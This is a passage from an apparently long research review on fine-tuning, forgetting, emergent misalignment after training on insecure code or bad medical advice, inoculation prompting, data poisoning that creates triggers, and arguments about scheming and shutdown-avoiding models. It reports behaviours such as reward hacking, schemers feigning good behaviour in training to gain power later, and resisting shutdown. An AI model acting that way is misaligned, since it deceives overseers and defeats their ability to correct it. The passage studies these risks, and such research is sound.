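ParityMNIST allowed many more runs, about 500 for each method. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and tested whether it could still recognize clothing. The forward KL between the starting policy and the trained one, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting best. A curve fitted to it had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL, but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, the R² of forward KL was 0.71.

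A correlation like this could arise because large training steps both move the policy and damage old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the labels directly. They calculated the perfect labelling nearest to the starting policy for each image and trained a network on examples drawn from it. This network forgot less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. (The formula for these "oracle" labels minimizes forward KL, which is infinite for any perfect policy if the start gives wrong labels any chance. If we allow a tiny error rate, both directions of KL lead to the conditioned policy.)

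In another test, one network was trained by reinforcement learning, and a second was trained on examples from the first. The second matched the first's trade-off between learning and forgetting. These two results are good evidence that, in this small task, the answers a network gives after training matter more than the algorithm used to train it. Nobody has explained why a change in how a network labels digits predicts what it forgets about clothing.

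### The theorem and the procedure in its proof

According to the theorem, policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the nearest optimal policy that the model can represent. For the robot at the junction, that policy would go left 62.5% of the time and right 37.5% of the time. But as we saw earlier, the plain softmax gradient makes the robot always go left, so the proof must be about something other than the plain softmax gradient.

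Appendix A first shows, correctly, that a single policy gradient step is a gradient step towards the current policy conditioned on success. The robot's current policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and conditioning on success gives the target (0.625, 0.375, 0). The gradient is the return, 0.8, times the target minus the current policy, which is (0.1, 0.06, −0.16), the same as before.

The appendix then treats this single step as equivalent to a complete fit. It analyses alternating projections, a procedure that conditions the policy on success, moves all the way to the representable policy that best fits the result, and repeats. The robot's softmax can get arbitrarily close to any policy, so this procedure takes it to 62.5% left in the first round and keeps it there.

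A gradient step covers only part of the distance to the target, and it changes the ratio of left to right. With a step size of 1, the ratio rises from 1.67 to 1.73, so the next target is 63.4% left. The target keeps moving in the same direction as training continues.

The appendix also claims that the fits need not be exact, provided the errors add up to a finite total. The plain gradient fails this condition because its error at each step is roughly the regret, which shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the total is infinite. The condition is also too weak to guarantee the result. Suppose the robot's first fit gives 70% left and 30% right, an error of only 0.013, and every later fit is exact. Conditioning on success preserves the ratio, so the robot stays at 70% left.

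Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions about which policies a model can represent. The robot's three scores avoid that problem, but the theorem's conclusion still fails for them. The conclusion holds for the natural policy gradient, as Müller and Cayci prove separately, and for the plain gradient if all the right answers start out equally likely.

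ParityMNIST is close to this special case. In pretraining, each digit image received a random label of the correct parity, so the starting network should have given similar probabilities to the correct answers. The toy model of Lochab and colleagues is a better test because the correct output that was most likely at the start ended up with nearly all the probability. Even in ParityMNIST, the success of the oracle labels suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the nearest policy.

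The experimental finding can hold without the theorem, because when the plain gradient settles on a single answer, it tends to settle on the successful answer the model was already most likely to give. For the robot, the divergence from the starting model is 0.69 for "always left" and 1.20 for "always right". A teacher who chooses answers without regard to the model will often require the larger change.

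Stopping early also helps keep the policy close to the starting model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) defines a useful comparison, the nearest policy with a given success rate. At time 100, the robot succeeds on 99.4% of trips and its policy has a divergence of 0.28 from the start, compared with 0.19 for the nearest policy with that success rate. The paper also notes that training a model on its own outputs is not enough to keep it close. In the self-distillation method it studies, the model writes the text, but a copy with extra information supplies the target for each token, and that target can be further away than the reward requires.

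### Replications and the models' own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions, it gained 11.1 percentage points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 on others. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. *GFT* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning moved a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters furthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting.

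KL predicted forgetting less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). They also fine-tuned models on the models' own correct answers, collected once before training. These answers are a sample from the starting policy conditioned on success, which is the perfect policy nearest to the starting one. The models still forgot a great deal. On general knowledge, the smallest Llama model ended at a divergence of 39, compared with 4 under GRPO.

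One likely reason is that the training set had at most five answers to each question. Training repeatedly on a few exact texts can push a model far from the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a model's own high-scoring answers to rehearse old tasks. On a sequence of eight tasks, Qwen2.5-7B then lost an average of 2.3 points on earlier tasks, compared with 4.3 when it rehearsed the original answers and 13.9 with no rehearsal.

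### Rival explanations

*Retaining by Doing* explains the difference with a distribution that has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. In its simulation, copying examples took probability from the old hump to cover the new target, while the reward-based method mainly moved the second hump. But when the starting distribution had only one hump, the reward-based method caused slightly more forgetting than copying examples did. So the explanation depends on pretrained models having parts that training can adjust independently.

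*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a two-part model, copying only new data drives the weight of the old part to zero, even though the model could represent both. The reward-based objective avoids this, but its target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the comparison partly assumes the result it is meant to explain.

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute forgetting to the teacher's style. Their model can express each of two answers in several equally correct wordings. The teacher always gives the right answer but favours some wordings. As the model learns these preferences, it raises the scores of the favoured wordings even on prompts where they express the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, supervised training makes a perfect model start to err on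 both the old task and the new one, while exact policy gradient keeps it perfect. The proof requires a starting model with no preference among wordings. If the model started with a preference, their update rule would strengthen whichever correct wording was already more common, much as it does at the junction.

Others doubt that on-policy training is necessary. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found supervised training settings with which models learned about as much and forgot far less. On one tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by about 1 point but preserved more than 9 points on old tasks. They also revisited the Llama experiment with the 38.5-point loss and found settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate on smaller models, but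 those models learned too little. The lower rate may have worked here because smaller batches allow more training steps in the same number of passes over the data.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the text's source more carefully. They trained a small model to match a teacher model's prediction for each token in text written by either model. Performance on old tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates. At the higher rate, it fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model wrote the text.

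These results show that learning from someone else's examples need not cause severe forgetting, but the source of the examples may still matter. On bar-exam questions, Joshi and colleagues' best supervised setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while an on-policy form of self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. Shenfeld and colleagues had varied the learning rate ninefold in their supervised runs, and neither of the newer studies repeated that comparison at lower rates.

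Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence, including navigation and financial charts. Both methods caused severe forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent it and slowed new learning. They argue that the penalty compares policies on the wrong prompts, those from the new task. They prove that a small KL divergence on an old task limits how much reward the model can lose there, but a small divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

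Two smaller studies suggest that distance is only part of the explanation. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two training methods that moved a model almost equally far by another measure of distance. The model retained 83% of its old performance with one method and 95% with the other. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than a supervised one, even though its KL divergence from the original on old tasks was larger. It kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model. This second study covers one model, and its reinforcement learning started from the supervised version. The heads it measured were ones used for the new task, so they reveal little about how the model stored its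 old skills.

### What a model may inherit from pretraining

If fine-tuning stays close to the starting model, the model's motives may come largely from pretraining. Suppose a model acts from a wish to help in 90% of its attempts and from a wish to please the grader in the other 10%, and both succeed equally often. Conditioning on success leaves the ratio at 9 to 1, while the plain policy gradient would increase the share of attempts that come from the wish to help.

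*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a selection bias towards initially likely answers. Because of this bias, a rare motive might never receive any reward, even if it would have earned the maximum.

Learning from examples gives the teacher more influence. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the model already has, while supervised training keeps only those the teacher demonstrates. In its experiments, a Qwen model and a Gemma model both learned from a larger Qwen model, and forgetting was more widespread in the Gemma model. A student seems to need less change when its teacher's habits resemble its own.

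The model is much less likely to keep its starting mix of motives when those motives earn different rewards. If helping succeeds half the time and pleasing the grader succeeds 60% of the time, conditioning on success once changes their shares only to 88% and 12%. But under the natural policy gradient, the odds of pleasing the grader rather than helping grow by a factor of e^(0.1t), and pleasing the grader becomes the more common motive at about t = 22. The reinforcement learning runs in these studies were fairly short, so they are weak evidence about what much longer training would preserve.

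Most of the benchmarks measure skills, which are only indirect evidence about motives. But the tests in *Retaining by Doing* included refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, and GRPO caused little or no average loss across the old tasks. Joshi and colleagues found that these two behaviours were among those that declined most when supervised training used too high a learning rate.

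A developer could estimate which optimal policy is nearest the starting model before training by sampling many attempts from that model, keeping the successful ones and studying how the model produced them. If several motives lead to equally successful attempts, each motive's share of those attempts is a first guess at what a short run of reinforcement learning will preserve. The guess covers only the kinds of prompts sampled, and even narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, as happened to models trained on bad advice.

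## Training on bad advice: why the broad solution beats the narrow one

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine and otherwise behave as before. Many models instead become harmful in general and may, for example, suggest violence to a user who wants to make money quickly. Both policies fit the training examples. Researchers have forced a model to learn the narrow policy, so they can compare it with the broad one that training selects.

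### An effect that experts failed to predict

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The training examples contained only code, but the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term when a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task also behaves harmfully in areas that the training did not cover. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result.

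The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study's 20% rate came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. In their own tests, training on insecure code had a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, so it is better for studying why the broad solution wins.

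### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The first attempt to limit the harm to bad medical advice was to add good advice on other topics to the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Eliminating the general misalignment took twelve good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

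A KL penalty worked much better. During training on bad medical advice, the objective also penalized any divergence from the original model's predictions on questions and answers about other topics. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

With a weaker penalty, some models also scored 0% on the general questions. But when the researchers scaled up these models' trained parameters, broad misalignment appeared. The models had learned the general solution and were suppressing it. The comparison therefore uses only models trained with a stronger penalty, which passed this check.

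The comparison uses three ways of changing the network. The simplest is a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the network's activity at one layer. The other two are low-rank adapters, which keep the original weight matrix fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it. One adapter has rank 1 and the other has rank 32, where rank is the number of columns in the first thin matrix.

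### Efficiency and stability

A solution is efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the parameters. To measure this, Soligo and colleagues multiplied each set of trained parameters by a range of factors and recorded the loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

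Zhao's equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 roughly illustrates why efficiency might matter. Let x₁ be how much training strengthens "harmful about medicine" and x₂ how much it strengthens "harmful about anything". Suppose each unit of x₂ affects the answers twice as much as a unit of x₁. The narrow solution, (1, 0), fits the medical examples perfectly, but gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at the smallest solution, (1/5, 2/5). Only x₂ affects answers about finance, so the model is 80% as harmful there as it is on medicine (2 × 2/5 = 4/5).

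Stability is how well a solution withstands random changes, and so is closely related to flatness. The researchers replaced the trained parameters x with

√(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x, and measured how quickly the training loss rose as ε increased. For the steering vector and both adapters, any given amount of noise raised the narrow solution's loss by more.

Soligo and colleagues also measured how much each solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text, for a given parameter norm, and found that the general solution changes them more. One interpretation is that pretraining left the model with a strong representation of harmfulness and only a weak one of harm confined to medicine. This is a hypothesis, because they ran no pretraining experiments. They also acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they have not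 tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize.

The general solution changed the parameters less than the narrow solution did, but its KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large, even on medical questions. Training on examples therefore did not select the policy closest to the original model in KL divergence, though reinforcement learning sometimes does.

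### Almost a tie

This is close to a controlled test of implicit bias, because both solutions came from the same starting model, the same bad advice and the same kinds of adapter. The narrow solution exists, so the result can't be explained by the model being unable to represent it. That explanation remained possible for the network that predicted orbits.

The researchers then trained from the narrow solution without the penalty. In both the steering-vector and adapter experiments, the model became broadly misaligned again. Training therefore favors the general solution for some reason besides reaching it first from the original model.

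However, the two solutions are only nearly tied, like the corridors worth 1 and 0.95. In the equation above, the loss at (1, 0) is zero, so once the penalty is removed, the gradient is zero and the parameters stay there. The real models moved because the narrow solution had a higher training loss. Some of the preference for the general solution therefore comes from the objective.

We should also expect a solution found under a penalty to have a higher loss, since the penalty makes training give up some accuracy on medicine in exchange for smaller changes elsewhere. The reversal is more informative than the difference in loss, because training returned to the broad solution once the penalty was removed, when it could have settled on a slightly better narrow solution nearby.

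It is still odd that a generally harmful model imitates bad medical advice better than one that is harmful only about medicine. One possible explanation is that the narrow solution has to recognize medical questions and incurs a large loss when it misses one. Suppose the general solution always gives the training answer a probability of 60%. The narrow solution gives it 65%, except on the 5% of questions that it fails to recognize as medical, where it gives 1%. The narrow solution's average probability is higher, at 61.8%, but its average loss (minus the log of the probability) is 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the general solution. However, language models recognize medical questions easily, which weakens this explanation. They could also treat doubtful cases as medical, which would not make them praise Nazis.

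Other attempts to find a better-behaved solution by ordinary training have failed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs where one had a lower training loss and behaved clearly better on other topics, but found no meaningful difference. All the runs may have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that are all broadly misaligned.

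Stopping training early helps with some datasets. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, the models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment was detectable. In five of seven runs, stopping at the right time avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Those models could still be slightly misaligned, because a model counted as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of training on average, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because medical harm is so close in meaning to the harms in their test.

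### How the wording of the prompts changes the result

Changing only the prompts in the training data, and not the answers, can also keep training from selecting the broad solution. Betley and colleagues made a version of their dataset in which users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on it did not seem to become broadly misaligned.

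Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They start every training example with an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was left out.

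The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on graded tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo instruction, which resembled an effective one but did not mention errors in the code, made no difference.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the harmful answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behaviour. For example, if the instruction already supplies nine-tenths of the required harm, the equation becomes x₁ + 2x₂ = 0.1, and harm on other topics falls from 0.8 to 0.08. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, supports this explanation. In a small experiment, the more strongly an instruction produced a trait before training, the better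 it tended to prevent the model from learning it. But the equation also implies that the model would learn much less of the narrow behaviour, which did not happen in the tests of emergent misalignment.

Anthropic reported a similar result in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study used Anthropic's production training environments, and inoculation substantially reduced the broad misalignment that followed from reward hacking. This extends the finding from copied examples to reinforcement learning.

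Inoculation does not necessarily leave the model with the narrow solution, though. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the version of the data where users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also misbehaved under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Training had produced a third policy, which gives harmful answers when something in the prompt resembles the training context.

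*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behaviour back most strongly when they put the network in an internal state similar to the one it had in training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Repeating the training instruction then produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, compared with 22% if another model had written them.

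Mixing in harmless data can have the same result. GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but an instruction to format answers as a Python string raised the rate to 25%. Soligo and colleagues' models became misaligned despite a much larger share of good advice. The results probably differ because code looks very different from conversation, so "harmful when there is code" is an easy rule to learn, whereas bad medical advice and good financial advice have the same format. Similarly, in the cheese-and-dish mazes, the goal that was more prominent in the input was easier to learn.

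In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where adding harmless data increased misalignment. They trained a model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that asked for it. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, the same rate as before training. When they diluted the data until only 20% of the examples were reward hacking, the rate under the instruction rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the task and the instruction always appear together in the undiluted data, and training links the bad behaviour to the task. Adding similar examples with neither the instruction nor the bad behaviour makes the instruction a better predictor of that behaviour, so it becomes a trigger. A developer who checks each dataset separately could miss this effect.

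### How general is the general solution?

Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless sports advice all learn nearly the same direction for misalignment in their internal activations. Removing one model's direction from the others made them behave better too. If this held for all datasets, "harmful in general" would be a single solution that many kinds of training reach.

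*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found exceptions. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The disagreement may be partly about which level of the network to compare. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that three of its five highest-ranked attention heads are in the same places in every misaligned model it tested.

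The harm also varies across questions. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model gave less harmful answers to questions that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is a strong correlation, given that the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. However, it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using the layer that gave the best correlation, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. For single questions, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores from activity before fine-tuning.

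Li and colleagues conclude that the model does not simply adopt an evil persona. When they instead instructed models to act evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, although it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 between models. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across the converted datasets. Most of these results are compatible with the finding that the broad solution is more efficient. The results also suggest that "broad" is a matter of degree, and that the format of the data helps determine how far the harm spreads.

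*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), suggests why this spreading happens. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features' directions overlap. If training pushes activity along one direction, any feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it gets 30% of the push. Minegishi and colleagues found that the features active on data that causes misalignment are closer to harmful features than the features active on other data. Removing the training examples closest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random. This could explain why harming only medical patients is inefficient, since training would have to strengthen one feature and also cancel the effect on its neighbours. But the reduction was modest, so other causes may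 also contribute.

*An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), is less of a challenge than its title suggests, because the researchers reproduced the original effect and did not compare broad and narrow solutions. They alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also found no internal signal that reliably coincided with the misalignment. These results are a good reason to distrust claims about quick cures and sudden internal transitions.

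A single rate of misalignment can also hide differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. They add that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

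Efficiency and stability might still help a developer predict which of two goals a model will learn. The developer could use a penalty to make one copy of the model learn each goal, compare the two copies, and then remove the penalties to see whether either copy changes. This takes much less compute than a full training run if a small adapter is enough, but someone has to think of both goals in advance. In this case, Betley and colleagues found the broad solution by accident.

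## Forecasting the motives of advanced models

In the bad-advice experiments, researchers could train a model into either of two solutions and compare them. Nobody can yet do this for the motives that most worry forecasters. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant, which earns reward when its work passes automatic tests and pleases a reviewer. One model might write good code because it wants what its developers intend. Another might want the reward itself. A third might want something quite different in the distant future, and write good code so that the developer will deploy it and give it more power. All three may act alike throughout training. ("Wanting" something here just means tending to choose actions that the model predicts will bring it about.)

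*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls the third model a schemer. A schemer must understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to earn reward. Carlsmith considers a model that pursues coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. He estimates a chance of about 25% that such a model would be a schemer if developers trained it with ordinary methods.

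### Counting the goals that lead to good behaviour

Part of that estimate comes from a counting argument:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, the model must want gold coins, or reward, or something closely tied to them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, provided that behaving well in training is a good way to gain power later.
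3. So most of the goals that earn high reward belong to schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step, which would follow if training were equally likely to pick any of these goals. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob much prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he will eat. Carlsmith therefore relies on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits this version is "unprincipled and informal".

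The second premise is also uncertain. A schemer might behave well to stop training from changing its goal, but training keeps adjusting the network and may change the goal anyway.

Even if schemer goals vastly outnumber other goals, that might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and points out that 100 training steps could cancel this advantage if each step halved it. But the steps can do this only if they respond to some difference between schemers and other models besides reward, since both earn the same reward.

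Training might select against schemers because scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and keep checking whether it can safely stop behaving well. If a network can perform 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input, and working out that it should behave well takes ten of them, that reasoning uses 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on the task.

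In return, a schemer can have a simpler goal. Carlsmith estimates that a model with a trillion parameters needs at most a million of them to represent a concept like honesty, so leaving the concept out would save at most 0.0001%. But a schemer needs the concept anyway to predict what its developers will reward. It leaves out only the link that would make honesty its goal, and 50 bits are enough to pick out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts.

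Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. This is plausible, but the two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows their relative weight in training. The disadvantage could also shrink if the model reasoned about its goal and its task in parallel, or remembered the conclusion.

### Drawing a goal at random

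Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove a theorem from a similar idea in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions that would make the agent's actions in training optimal. They assume the agent learns one of these goals, drawn uniformly at random, and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

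For example, suppose a robot can shut down or go to one of three unfamiliar rooms and stay there. It receives the shutdown reward once, but a room's reward at every step. If shutting down is optimal under some goal, the shutdown reward must be higher than any room's. Swapping the shutdown reward with a room's gives a new goal under which the robot should avoid shutdown. This goal is also training-compatible, because the robot never shut down or entered these rooms in training. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that don't, so at most a quarter of the goals favour shutdown. With n rooms, the robot should avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

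The actual share can be much higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward. If we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal for only one goal in 4,000. But the theorem assumes that rewards are never negative. If we draw them between −1 and 1 instead, all three rooms may have negative rewards, and shutdown is optimal for about one goal in eight.

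The proof builds on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which shows that agents need not be optimal to have such tendencies. It is enough that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices in the right way.

The weakest assumption is the random draw, because it treats the rewards in new states as unrelated to anything the agent learned. Krakovna and Kramar use CoinRun to illustrate training-compatible goals, but it is also evidence against this assumption. Moving the coin puts the agent in states it never visited in training. A goal drawn at random would give these states arbitrary rewards, so different agents should head for arbitrary places. The real agents kept running to the end of the level, because the unintended goal they had learned continued a pattern from training. Whether an advanced model would resist shutdown likewise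 depends on which patterns it continues, and we can't infer that from the number of alternatives to shutdown.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds limits on how well such results predict the behaviour of future systems. It argues that the results predict behaviour better if those systems will have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

### What should we count?

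Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same kind of argument would prove that neural networks can't generalize. In an earlier experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so almost all such functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks generalize.

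"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" argues that the counting argument for scheming fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle gives different results depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count four types of model (one with the intended goal, one with a closely related goal, one that wants reward, and a schemer), each has a 25% chance. If we count individual goals, nearly all the probability goes to schemers, because many different goals could motivate scheming.

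*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

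Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. Counting them would make more sense if a network had a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill in many ways. They expect networks to learn habits tied to particular contexts, and treat a goal as a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. The maze-solving network partly supports them, since its tendency to head for the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. But changing a single number inside that network could redirect the mouse, so an internal representation of a target can also help to cause behaviour.

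Several readers replied in the comments on their essay that we should count networks or programs rather than functions, because there are many more ways to write a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose a program is a string of 100 random bits, and a rule for addition takes up the first 20. About one program in 2²⁰ contains the rule. A program without any rule has to match the training answers by luck, and if those answers contain 40 bits, about one program in 2⁴⁰ will do so. Programs that add therefore outnumber the lucky ones by about a million to one. This way of counting correctly predicts generalization, so the objection about addition doesn't refute it.

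The training data can't settle which motives an advanced model will have, because all the candidates fit it. Suppose specifying the intended goal takes k bits, the machinery for scheming takes s bits, and a schemer can have almost any goal. The odds of a schemer over a model with the intended goal are then roughly 2^(k − s) to 1. If k is 50, schemers are about a billion times as common when s is 20 and about a billion times rarer when s is 80. Nobody has measured k or s for a real network.

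One commenter argues that any sufficiently powerful model will already be able to plan and deceive, which would make s small. But the model would still need something to connect its long-term goal to good behaviour in training. Program length also ignores the time that extra reasoning takes. Volume in parameter space would be a more realistic measure, but researchers have mostly tested it on small classifiers, and even there gradient descent often differed from random search.

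The addition example shows that training has strong biases that a simple count misses. These biases are reassuring only if they work against schemers. A bias towards generalization doesn't obviously do so, since a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. Belrose and Pope point to another bias, towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. They suggest that it works against schemers, because a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a real opportunity. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems too confident. Some models trained on insecure code behaved well until a small change to the prompt made it resemble their training data, so networks can learn to change their behaviour sharply in response to small cues.

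*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives a biological comparison. Very few possible genomes for an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs anyway. To predict this, we would need to know what evolution selects for.

### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris took this approach to AI motives in 2025. Their behavioural selection model asks which motives would lead a model to act in ways that make training strengthen those same motives. For the coding assistant, a simplified causal graph is:

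actions → tests passed and reviewer's approval → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

A motive's influence in deployment is how much it affects what the model does after release. To judge a motive, we find what it aims at on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim would also increase the motive's influence. A model that wants reward will pass the tests and please the reviewer, so training strengthens its desire for reward. A model that wants long-term power will do the same, because it can gain power only by first gaining influence.

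Three families of motive do as well as possible under this model. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or something just before it on the graph, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after influence in deployment. The third family is made up of mixtures of narrower motives, such as wanting to pass tests and wanting to flatter the reviewer, that together happen to produce the best-rewarded behaviour.

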